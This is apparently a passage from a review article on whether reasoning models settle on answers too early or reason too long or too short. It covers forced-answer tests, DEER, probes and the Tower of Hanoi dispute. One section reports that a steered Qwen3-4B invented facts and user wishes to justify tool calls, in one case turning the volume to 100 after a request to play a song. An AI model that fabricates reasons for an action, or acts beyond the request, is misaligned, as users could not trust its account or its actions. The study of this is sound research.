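These could be oddities, so the researchers also forced answers at the same points using two different wordings. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain and 16% of the time in the final third. A model that had settled on a wrong answer should give that same answer under both wordings, so the request itself seems to produce many of the early forced answers. Some may still reflect a real early answer, since the wordings agreed in the other 46% of early cases.

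In a smaller exploratory run, two people labelled all 134 cases in which the forced answers had agreed on a wrong value. They concluded that the model had not converged on the answer in 56.7% of cases and had settled on it in 24.6%. The other 18.7% were quirks of format, such as the letter D. These percentages are less reliable than the results of the test of wordings, because they come from one model on one benchmark with a limit of 3,072 tokens, and the labellers knew that every answer was wrong.

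Requiring longer agreement makes stopping more reliable but saves fewer tokens. A rule that waited for twelve matching answers in a row still saved 32% of the tokens, but 216 of its stops (10.6%) were on answers that the model would later have abandoned. In 155 of these, the model would have gone on to correct a wrong answer. In 16 it would have abandoned a right one, and in 45 it would have exchanged one wrong answer for another. Some imbalance is expected because most of the chains ended correctly, so stopping before the answer changed was more likely to prevent a correction than to preserve a right answer. Nearly nine in ten stops were on the model's eventual answer, so long agreement is informative, but it is not reliable enough for a stopping rule that must preserve accuracy.

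Mo and colleagues went on to test 3,520 rules based on agreement. Before looking at the held-out data, they set three standards, or gates, each with a maximum loss of accuracy and a minimum saving of tokens. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and run. No agreement rule passed any of the gates. A method called DEER, which uses the model's confidence in a trial answer, passed all three:

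| Gate | Maximum accuracy loss | Minimum token saving | Smallest loss by an agreement rule with that saving | DEER's loss and saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 points | 10% | 2.66 points | 0.33 points, 28.2% |
| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 6.17 points | 1.03 points, 29.6% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | 2.75 points, 31.9% |

The agreement rules came closer to passing under a different weighting. The protocol counts each of the 18 combinations equally, so a benchmark with six problems matters as much as one with a hundred. When Mo and colleagues weighted every problem equally, the best rule within the conservative limit on accuracy saved 9.13% of tokens, just short of the required 10%, and all the rules still failed. One sentence in the paper's appendix implies that DEER also failed the conservative gate, but this contradicts the results in the rest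 of the paper.

### What DEER does differently

DEER, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, also forces answers. It has the model write a trial answer at a natural break in the reasoning, such as a point where the model is about to change direction. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) explains that DEER averages the model's highest probability at each token of that answer. If the average is above a threshold, the model stops reasoning. With a threshold of 0.995, for example, a three-token trial answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98 would average 0.98, so the model would continue.

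DEER therefore measures how strongly the model favours an answer at one moment, while an agreement rule checks whether the answer has changed. Mo and colleagues tested the choice of measure separately from the choice of when to check it. Among rules that lost at most one point of accuracy, the best saving was 0.2% when agreement was checked at their regular intervals. Switching to confidence at the same intervals raised it to 13.9%, while keeping agreement but checking at DEER's natural breaks raised it only to 3.9%.

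High confidence is an unreliable signal in some models. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) notes that Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires the model to produce its end-of-reasoning marker after the trial answer. On one mathematics benchmark, using the marker alone gave higher accuracy than using the confidence score alone. In the tests by Mo and colleagues, lowering the confidence threshold from 0.97 to 0.95 roughly doubled DEER's loss of accuracy, from 2.75 to 5.87 points.

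### Why agreement between separate chains is different

Agreement is much better evidence when it comes from separate attempts. In self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model answers the same question several times from the beginning, and the most common final answer is used. If one chain of thought contains a mistake, answers from chains without that mistake can outnumber its answer.

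Suppose that each of three independent chains has a 70% chance of being right and that there is only one possible wrong answer. The majority is right if all three chains are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

Voting among three chains raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4%. All three agree on the right answer 34.3% of the time and on the wrong one 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time.

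Now suppose the three answers are readings of a single chain, and each repeats the one before. They always agree, and the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one reading, so their agreement adds no evidence that the answer is right.

Real cases fall between these extremes. Separate chains from one model can share a misconception, and if each had only a 30% chance of being right, voting would lower accuracy to 21.6%. Successive forced answers from one chain are not perfect copies of each other, since the model writes more text between them. In one set of 1,500 chains, Mo and colleagues found 186 in which every forced answer agreed, and 97.8% of those were correct. However, a stopping rule cannot use this agreement because it can be confirmed only after the chain has finished.

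### Which claims of early commitment hold up?

The findings of Mo and colleagues most weaken claims that a model has finished because its forced answers have stopped changing. They are less of a problem for studies that compare earlier answers with the final one. In the −24/25 problem, for instance, a confidence trajectory would count the repeated 0 as disagreement with the final answer and correctly show the model as unsettled. A placeholder inflates an early confidence reading only if it matches the final answer, which is more likely in a question with four options than in an open-ended problem.

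An early answer that matches the final one may be only the model's best guess at that point, and a differently worded prompt might have produced another answer. A claim of early commitment based on one wording therefore needs further support. Gai and colleagues sample several answers at each checkpoint, which helps to show how firmly the model prefers one, but taking more samples with the same prompt cannot show how much the wording matters.

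Claims based on several instruments are better supported because the instruments have different weaknesses. Boppana and colleagues compare activation probes, forced answers and a second model's reading of the text. The wording of a forced answer can't influence a probe that runs on the original text. Their probes could still respond to an answer that the model is about to mention, but Han and colleagues found that this did not explain the early signal in Qwen3-8B on similar multiple-choice questions.

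Scalena and colleagues add a test that changes the reasoning. They use forced answering to find the sentence at which the model's confidence jumps most, then alter numbers before or after that point and force an answer again. On a set of competition problems, altering 20% of the numbers in the earlier text left the answer unchanged in 61% of runs, compared with 95% for the later text. This is good evidence that the later text mattered less to the answer. Their activation probes are weaker evidence because they learned from labels produced by forced answering and could have picked up its errors.

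### What evidence does a claim of premature closure need?

Identifying premature closure first requires evidence that the model had settled on an answer. Ideally, the model would give the same answer when the question is reworded and rarely depart from it across repeated samples, and an activation probe with suitable controls would also indicate that answer. The case for early commitment is stronger if changing the later reasoning leaves the answer unchanged.

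A model that settles on an answer early may still have given the best answer it can, so researchers also need to show that more reasoning would have helped. If the model stopped too soon, they can make it continue from the same point and see whether its accuracy improves. Early commitment is harder to test this way, because if later text no longer affects the answer, continuing the same chain won't improve it, even if the model could have solved the problem by considering other answers for longer. A better test is to compare the result with fresh attempts at the same question in which the model settles later.

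The last requirement is confidence that exceeds accuracy over many questions. The share of matching forced answers is a poor measure of confidence, because a model can repeat the same placeholder every time it is forced to answer. Suppose a model appears to have settled early on 200 questions, with an average stated confidence of 90%. Its early answers are right on 120 of them, or 60%, and attempts that settle later are right on 150, or 75%. The model loses 15 points of accuracy by settling early and is overconfident by 30 points. If its stated confidence were 60%, it would still have settled too soon, but it would have accurately warned users how often it was wrong. If the later attempts were also right on only 120 questions, the model would be overconfident, but there would be no evidence that settling early had reduced its accuracy.

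## Do reasoning models settle on an answer before they finish reasoning?

Reasoning models often settle early on questions they can answer from memory, while on harder questions they tend to reach the answer as they reason. An early answer may reflect knowledge the model already has, or it may be a guess the model keeps even when its reasoning or the evidence supports a different answer.

### Recall questions and harder questions

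Boppana and colleagues compared two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly tests recall. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually take several steps to solve. At successive points in each chain of thought, the researchers tried to identify the model's final answer using activation probes, forced answers and a second model that read the text.

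On MMLU, the probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start, but the reader needed much more of the text. On GPQA, all three methods started low and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measure this contrast with a performativity rate, the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rises over the chain and how fast the reader's does. If the probe's accuracy climbs steadily from 85% to 95% while the reader's climbs from 10% to 90%, the slopes are 0.1 and 0.8, and the rate is 0.7. If both climb from 30% to 90%, the rate is 0.

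| Model and benchmark | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference is large for R1 but smaller for GPT-OSS, whose rate on the harder questions is still about half its rate on the easier ones. The researchers trained the probes on MMLU and reused them on GPQA, so the probes may have been less sensitive on GPQA. But forced answering, which needs no training, shows the same pattern.

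A rate near zero can mean that a model settled late, but a model that gave its answer in the first sentence and never changed it would also score near zero, because neither accuracy could rise. R1's accuracy on GPQA started low, which rules out the second explanation for R1.

Larger models settled earlier. Boppana and colleagues also tested smaller models trained on R1's output. On MMLU, the probe's accuracy for the smallest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain. They suggest that larger models store more of the relevant knowledge in their weights. Gai and colleagues found a similar trend in three Qwen3 models answering chemistry questions before any reinforcement learning. Premature confidence became more common as the models grew from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, even among correct answers.

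Two of R1's chains on MMLU show that the model can either keep or change an answer after the probe's confidence in it reaches 90%. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was already more than 90% confident of the final answer before R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, and that confidence did not change. The other question asked what a line of code would print in Python 3. R1 leaned towards the answer for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38 the model considered how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer.

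### Why checking rarely changes the answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then keep going, checking it or trying another method. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this extra text. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another language model to find every candidate answer in each chain. They call the text between consecutive candidates a reflection.

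More than 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over the five sets, final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers.

The low correction rate is not strong evidence of premature closure, because most of the first answers were right and a careful checker would have left them alone too. Suppose 100 chains each contain a first answer followed by four reflections, which makes 400 reflections. The first answer is right in 85 chains, and the model keeps it. If the model corrects 5 of the 15 wrong answers, it has fixed a third of its errors, but only 1.25% of its reflections are corrective. Even if it corrected all 15, the rate would be just 3.75%.

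The models also repeated themselves more on easier problems, where they had less to correct. Qwen3-8B gave about seven candidate answers per chain on MATH500 and about four on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that the model goes on to correct. We can estimate this for Qwen3-8B from the accuracies that Kang and colleagues report. They also used a small detector to stop the model at its first candidate answer, which gives a second estimate of how many errors the extra reasoning prevents.

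| Problem set | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Wrong first answers corrected (net) | Errors prevented, from the stopping experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 2% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9% | 70.8% | 9% | 17% |
| AMC | 91.6% | 92.8% | 14% | 30% |
| OlympiadBench | 72.7% | 80.3% | 28% | 14% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 97.4% | 67% | 54% |
| Average | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% | 20% |

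The two estimates differ on individual sets, partly because neither way of finding the first answer is perfect. Human checkers accepted about 94% of the extracted answers, so some apparent corrections may be extraction errors, and the detector may sometimes have stopped the model before it had a real answer. But on average, both estimates suggest that further reasoning removed about a fifth of the errors. Stopping at the first answer reduced token use by about 30% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

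Other models corrected a smaller share of their wrong first answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 62.3% to 65.1%, a net correction of only 7% of those answers, though it had twice as many to correct. That could be premature closure, but the model may also have been unable to solve those problems however long it considered other answers.

Kang and colleagues tried to teach two models to correct mistakes by fine-tuning them on chains of thought from Qwen3-8B. They varied the share of problems whose chain included a corrected mistake from none to all. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that the next one was right stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, and it did not consistently rise with more corrections in the training data. They also compared two other models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers became 4.6 and 7.7 points more accurate, while the contribution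 of reflections to accuracy grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. This result doesn't show whether the models became less willing to revise, because better first answers would produce it either way.

Some second thoughts do reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues identified 215 of 522 R1 chains on MMLU in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that level. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared 0.020 times per step in these chains and 0.045 times per step in the rest. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur almost exclusively alongside large shifts of belief. This overstates the result, since the confident chains still had them at nearly half the rate of the others. The moments also did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe. On MMLU, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as at other times,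 but on GPQA it was not, and the results changed with the size of the window the researchers used.

### When the first guess is wrong

On the 2024 AIME problems, R1 and QwQ-32B must have reached most of their correct answers by reasoning rather than by justifying a first guess, because their most common first guesses were almost always wrong. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by making three reasoning models answer before any reasoning, 64 times per question and with several different prompts. R1's most common guess was right 3.3% of the time, and its answer after reasoning was right 76.7% of the time. QwQ-32B went from 0% to 73.3%.

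Wrong guesses still affected the reasoning that followed. When a guess conflicted with the answer the model worked out, it prolonged the reasoning, which is almost the opposite of premature closure. Dang and colleagues split the questions by how far the guesses were from the model's eventual answer. In the half with the larger gap, chains of thought were 21% to 43% longer, depending on the model and task. The models took about as long to reach their first worked answer in both halves, so the extra length came mostly from rechecking. For example, when R1 counted the letter r in "strawberry", it guessed 2, worked out 3, and then kept doubting its count.

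Dang and colleagues tested whether the guess causes the extra checking by removing the question from the prompt as soon as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached a first answer. The reasoning after that point became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy held steady or improved. However, a model also needs the question for ordinary checking, so removing it does more than suppress the guess.

Their other experiment changed the guess. They took 500 letter-counting questions on which the model's guesses were close to its final answer and, for each question, trained the model on 50 rewordings of a false statement of the count. As a control, they trained it on false statements about other words. Average length rose from 355.5 tokens in the control to 454.9, and accuracy fell from 89.5% to 83.4%. They also took 500 questions on which the guesses were far off and trained the model on the correct count. Length fell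 from 600.8 tokens to 412.1, and accuracy rose from 67.0% to 76.6%.

The model usually reached the right answer despite the false count. The six-point drop is some of the most direct evidence that a wrong first impression can damage the final answer, although the training may also have disturbed the spelling knowledge the model uses to count.

### Decisions made before the reasoning starts

Some choices seem to be readable from a model's activations before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues studied how models choose between calling a tool, such as a search function or a weather service, and replying without one. They trained simple probes to predict this choice from the activations of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B just before the first token of reasoning. Across the four combinations of model and benchmark, the probes' AUC was always above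 0.90, and above 0.95 in three.

Predictability dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then recovered to nearly perfect. The probe read the same decision at the start and end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, so the reasoning may have changed up to a fifth of the decisions. Part of the early signal may come from the prompt. One benchmark mixes requests that match an available tool with requests that do not, so a probe could predict the decision well by detecting only the match, even if the model had not yet decided.

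The researchers therefore tried to change the decision with a technique called activation steering. They subtracted the average activations in cases without a tool call from the average in cases with one, then added or subtracted a multiple of the difference while the model worked. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering. Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction reversed none.

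In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, the model replied that it could not play the song. With steering, it noted the same mismatch, reasoned that the user must want the volume tool, and set the volume to 100.

Such rationalisation was common. Esakkiraja and colleagues used two other language models as judges to classify how the steered text differed from the original. On one benchmark, steering towards a tool call reversed 62 of Qwen3-4B's 100 decisions, and the judges agreed on how to classify 58 of them. In 53 of those, the steered text supported the call with invented facts, default values or user wishes. In the other 5, it mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it on weak grounds.

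This shows that a model can write a chain of thought defending a decision that the reasoning did not produce, but not how often that happens without steering. The researchers also kept steering while the model reasoned, so the results do not isolate its state before reasoning began. On the same benchmark, steering Qwen3-4B towards a tool call reversed 62% of decisions with reasoning on, but only 29% with it off. If the model had already decided and its reasoning had no effect, switching reasoning off should have made little difference. The written reasoning may have helped steering change the final decision, although steering also had more tokens to act on when the model reasoned.

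### Are confident chains worse reasoned?

Gai and colleagues asked whether reasoning chains contain more mistakes when the model is confident from the start. They used two 32-billion-parameter models, of which only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a dedicated reasoning model. The questions came from four benchmarks: CSQA (common sense), GPQA (science), LSAT (legal reasoning) and MuSR (long puzzles such as murder mysteries). Another language model, o3-mini, split each chain into single statements and checked each one against the question and the earlier statements.

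| Benchmark | Flaws per prematurely confident chain | Flaws per progressively confident chain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.47 | 0.17 | 2.8 |
| LSAT | 5.84 | 4.36 | 1.3 |
| GPQA | 2.78 | 2.50 | 1.1 |
| MuSR | 1.14 | 1.05 | 1.1 |

The difference is large only on CSQA. On MuSR it is so small that it reverses at some of the other thresholds the researchers tried for calling a chain premature.

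Wrong answers tend to come with flawed reasoning, so they could account for some of the difference. On CSQA, 40.0% of the prematurely confident chains had at least one flaw, but among the prematurely confident chains with correct answers, 10.0% did. These figures imply that at least a third of the prematurely confident chains ended in a wrong answer, even if every wrong answer came with a flaw.

Among correct answers, the gap is smaller, at 10.0% against 4.8% on CSQA and 71.4% against 56.8% on GPQA. The CSQA figure for prematurely confident chains moves from 10.0% to 7.4% to 12.5% as the threshold rises in small steps, which suggests that it is based on few chains.

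The flaw labels are also only as reliable as the model that assigned them. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced o3-mini as the judge, the difference on CSQA shrank to 30.0% against 20.4%, and R1 found a flaw in every MuSR chain. One of the paper's examples looks mislabelled. The question asks which idea a man called James might not like. The model writes that he would probably favour one option, "control model", and answers with another, "manual". Gai and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, but ruling out an option James would like is a sensible way to answer the question.

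The most common type of flaw, a final answer that conflicts with the reasoning before it, still hints that the model may have settled on its answer early. In the murder example, the model explained why murder leads to jail and then chose jail as the thing murder prevents. On CSQA, prematurely confident chains had 0.23 such flaws on average, compared with 0.09 for the others. A model that had fixed its answer beforehand might well produce such conflicts, but so might one that lost track of a negative in the question, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the flaw counts.

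### Early knowledge or harmful commitment?

A model's early answer can match its final one either because the model has already solved the problem or because it is stuck on a guess. These cases can be told apart when the early answer is wrong and the model then encounters evidence against it, because only a stuck model will keep its answer.

On recall questions, most of the evidence suggests that models know their answer early. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 on MMLU as soon as the probe was 95% confident, it kept 97% of its accuracy and used 68% fewer tokens, so most of the text after that point was unnecessary. They did not compare these answers with fresh attempts that settled later, so R1 might have been able to do better. On difficult mathematics, models go from almost no correct first guesses to more than 70% correct answers, which shows that they routinely abandon a wrong first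 guess.

Evidence that early commitment is harmful comes mainly from cases where the model could have done better. *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) examines only questions about images that the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B got wrong after reasoning step by step. In 33.8% of these errors, the wrong option was ahead by the midpoint of the chain and stayed ahead at every later checkpoint.

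That percentage is hard to interpret because, like the 2005 review of diagnostic errors, the study has no correct answers for comparison. The wrong option's lead is also weak evidence that the model had committed to it. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the wrong option's average score was 0.285 and the correct option's was 0.266, which is closer to indecision than to certainty. The correct option was slightly ahead before the reasoning began, so on average the reasoning seems to have moved the model toward the wrong answer rather than justified an initial mistake.

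Further tests by Pan and colleagues make a better case for harm. They compared the answer options' scores when the model had the real image and when it had a blank, blurred or unrelated one. By the end of the reasoning chain, the real image added 0.074 to the correct option's score and only 0.015 to the wrong option's. They then left the written reasoning unchanged and shifted some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the image while it gave its final answer. Depending on the benchmark, this corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of the errors and made 1.4% to 3.4% of the correct answers wrong. In the corrected cases, the model had evidence for the right answer but gave more weight to what it had already written.

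A wrong start can also lower accuracy by itself. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) gave models partial solutions to grid puzzles and inserted typical reasoning errors. Starting down a wrong path lowered accuracy by about 11 points on two types of puzzle, connecting islands with bridges and placing monsters among mirrors. Repeating the same reasoning was among the most common patterns in the models' own chains, but inserting it did no measurable harm. How often a model repeats or confirms itself is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses. However, the researchers chose the inserted paths, and a model might find its own wrong starts easier or harder to abandon.

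## Do reasoning models think for too short or too long a time?

Reasoning models do both, sometimes within a single response. Researchers use "overthinking" for when a model keeps reasoning after more reasoning has stopped helping, and "underthinking" for when it abandons a promising line of reasoning before working it through. A model that underthinks often still writes a great deal, because it keeps starting again.

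In December 2024, Chen and colleagues published an early study of overthinking with the sum 2+3 in its title. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models wrote tens or hundreds of times as much as ordinary language models on trivial problems and gained little accuracy. Much of that text is merely wasteful, but extra reasoning can also make the outcome worse, which *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls "harmful overthinking".

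### Leaving a good idea too soon

Suppose a model working on the 41 puzzle tries 7×5+10+4, gets 49, and stops trying combinations with 7×5. Changing one sign would have solved the puzzle, since 7×5+10−4 = 41. Instead the model spends hundreds of tokens on combinations that start with 10×4 or 10×5, then submits 42.

This model closed prematurely on an approach. It ruled out 7×5 on weak evidence, much as a doctor might rule out the right diagnosis and then keep ordering tests for the others. But it did not settle on an answer. If it had been forced to answer at several points in its reasoning, its answers would probably have kept changing, and the response would be long.

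Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, looked for this pattern in QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. They used another language model to split each response into "thoughts" wherever the text changed approach, often at a word such as "alternatively". Wrong responses used 225% more tokens than correct ones on average and switched approach 418% more often. Those figures alone don't establish underthinking, because models both switch approach more often and give more wrong responses on harder problems.

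Wang and colleagues therefore asked whether the abandoned thoughts could have led to the answer. Two models distilled from R1 judged each thought, and it counted as correct if either judge gave it the top confidence score. By this standard, more than 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. The underthinking score then measures how much of a wrong response came after the first one:

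underthinking = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens)

In the paper's main example, the first thought was on the right track. It ended at token 411 of 7,681, so the score is 1 − 411/7681 = 0.946. A wrong response with no thought on the right track scores 0, since the model may not have understood the problem. Wang and colleagues average the score over wrong responses only.

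The judges saw the correct answer, which invites the hindsight bias that affects reviewers of medical errors. In a test on the final thoughts of 90 responses, they recognised 82.9% of the correct thoughts and 81.8% of the incorrect ones, so they passed about 18% of the incorrect thoughts as correct. If such mistakes were independent, the judges would have a 1 − 0.818⁶ = 70% chance of approving at least one thought in a response made up of six incorrect ones, and the paper's example has 25 thoughts. The mistakes are probably not independent, but they could still account for a good part of the paper's 70% figure. Accuracy rose when Wang and colleagues made the model less likely to write words that signal a switch between thoughts, which is better evidence.

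*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, the number of thoughts shorter than some limit, such as 100 tokens. All six models tested produced short thoughts, with more of them on harder problems and in failed attempts. This count is hard to interpret because a model may be right to drop a dead end after 50 tokens, and a longer response has room for more short thoughts even if the model is no hastier.

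### Does length keep pace with difficulty?

In *ProBench* (2025), a test of competitive programming, reasoning models wrote about 60% more on medium problems than on easy ones, but only 15% more on hard problems than on medium ones. *ProBench* suggests that the models may be reasoning too little on the hard problems. However, nobody knows how much longer a hard programming problem should take, so 15% could be too little or enough.

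*Think How to Think* (2025) compares a reasoning model with an ordinary model of the same size. The reasoning model's responses were about four times as long on both easy school word problems and harder competition problems, and it scored 5.3 points higher on the easy set and 22.4 points higher on the hard one. This suggests that the reasoning model doesn't adjust its effort much to the difficulty of the problem, although the ordinary model may also have left less room for improvement on the easy set.

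Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, used the results of each of two small models to gauge how difficult problems were for the other. Each model answered every problem ten times. On the MATH benchmark, both models wrote more on problems that only one could reliably solve than on problems that both could, so length increased with difficulty. This pattern did not hold for problems they could not solve. R1-Distill averaged 7,387 tokens on problems that it always failed but the other model sometimes solved, and 6,500 on problems that both always failed.

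Su and colleagues call this underthinking, but the finding fits early stopping better because it concerns short responses. It is weak evidence either way, because they capped responses at 8,000 tokens. Many of these attempts were probably cut off, so we can't tell from the averages where the models would have stopped by themselves.

The same paper finds that longer responses to a given question tend to be less accurate once they pass a certain length. The token cap might also contribute to this, because a response that reaches it before finishing counts as wrong. But *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) excludes unfinished responses and still finds that correct responses to a question are typically shorter than wrong ones, even though harder questions get longer responses overall.

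Response length seems to matter most on questions a model solves only some of the time. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that accuracy on these questions peaked when a response was about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell when it was much shorter or longer. Accuracy was high at nearly every length on easy questions and low at every length on the hardest, so a short response to one of the hardest questions is not necessarily premature.

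Overthinking is also easy to overestimate. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026), six open models produced an average of 64.3% of their reasoning tokens after the point where forced answers were most accurate. But accuracy measurements are noisy, and if true accuracy were flat and the measured peak fell at random, half of the tokens would still come after it on average. The excess over 50% is therefore more informative than the full 64.3%.

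### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that models reason less when a puzzle becomes too hard for them. They used puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

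Models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew. They began to use fewer near the size at which their accuracy fell to zero, although they were mostly far below their length limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objected that the puzzles tested how much a model could write. At about ten tokens per move, the answer alone soon exceeds a 64,000-token limit:

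| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 328,000 |

When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials. The program is also a textbook exercise, so writing it doesn't show that a model could carry out the moves. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same number of disks as without it.

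Token limits can't explain failures at eight disks, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine. He suggests that they chose to stop, citing a response that broke off "to avoid making this too long". That would be a kind of early stopping, though of the answer and not necessarily of the reasoning. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reply that models usually made an illegal move long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 for eight disks. A model that had only stopped listing moves early would leave a correct but incomplete list. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the test with three models and never saw a truncated response.

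In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so it had much less to write in each response. It still began to fail at about eight disks, and it used fewer tokens per request when the puzzle was too large for it to solve. Two copies of the model working together failed on smaller puzzles. They kept using many tokens, though, often moving disks back and forth endlessly, so failure doesn't always come with reduced effort.

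Lawsen's other objection was right. In a second puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat that held three, which is impossible with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues then limited their analysis to smaller cases, in which the models mostly failed with three or more pairs. A puzzle's size is a poor guide to its difficulty, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini could bring 100 pairs across in a boat for four but struggled with five pairs in a boat for three.

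The fall in effort seems real, but it would be premature closure only if more reasoning could have solved the puzzle. For the Tower of Hanoi, it might not have. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, and never corrects a mistake, would complete the 31 moves for five disks in 73% of attempts, but the 255 moves for eight disks in only 8%. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied similar tasks, in which a model must keep exact track of a changing state. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% at 10 steps to 34% at 30. Prompting models to reason for longer raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, whereas letting them use software tools raised it from 17–42% to 76–94%.

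### Making a model continue

A more direct test for early stopping is to prevent the model from stopping. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, which suppresses the marker that ends the reasoning and adds the word "Wait" so that the model continues. On the 2024 AIME, it raised accuracy from 50% to 57%, or about two more of the 30 problems. Mo and colleagues cite this gain as evidence that a model can present an answer as final before it has finished reasoning. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tried the technique on other models in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?* and report that it helps only in some cases.

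A model's failure to improve with a higher token limit is hard to interpret. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by RLVR with a limit of 4,000 tokens per rollout. Afterwards the model wrote about 5,000 tokens per AIME problem even when allowed 64,000, while the original model wrote about 27,000. The original was 30.2 points more accurate at the 64,000-token limit, so longer reasoning clearly could solve more of these problems.

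Yet forcing the trained model to continue, up to four times per response, left its AIME accuracy at 64,000 tokens unchanged. The model gained 2.7 points on the science questions of GPQA and 5.0 on a programming benchmark. Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning rather than just teaching it to stop early. That may be right, but forcing the model to continue added fewer than 3,000 tokens, so its responses were still far shorter than the original model's. A model that has learned to finish quickly may also respond to "Wait" by repeating its answer.

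Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added several irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew longer. In the transcripts, models consider the simple answer and then go back to the irrelevant numbers.

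Gema and colleagues designed these questions to provoke such failures and found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. But on the questions they designed, the model did best when it kept its quick answer, which was right.

### Effort settings on current models

Users of many current models can choose how much the model reasons. OpenAI's scale runs from none to max, and Claude's from low to max, according to *Exstill* (2026). Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that, within the chosen setting, Claude evaluates each request and decides whether to think and how much. According to AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude almost always thinks at the default high setting but may skip thinking on simpler problems at lower settings. A model that mistakes a hard question for a simple one could therefore answer without any extended reasoning. Neither the Anthropic nor the AWS document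 reports how often such mistakes happen.

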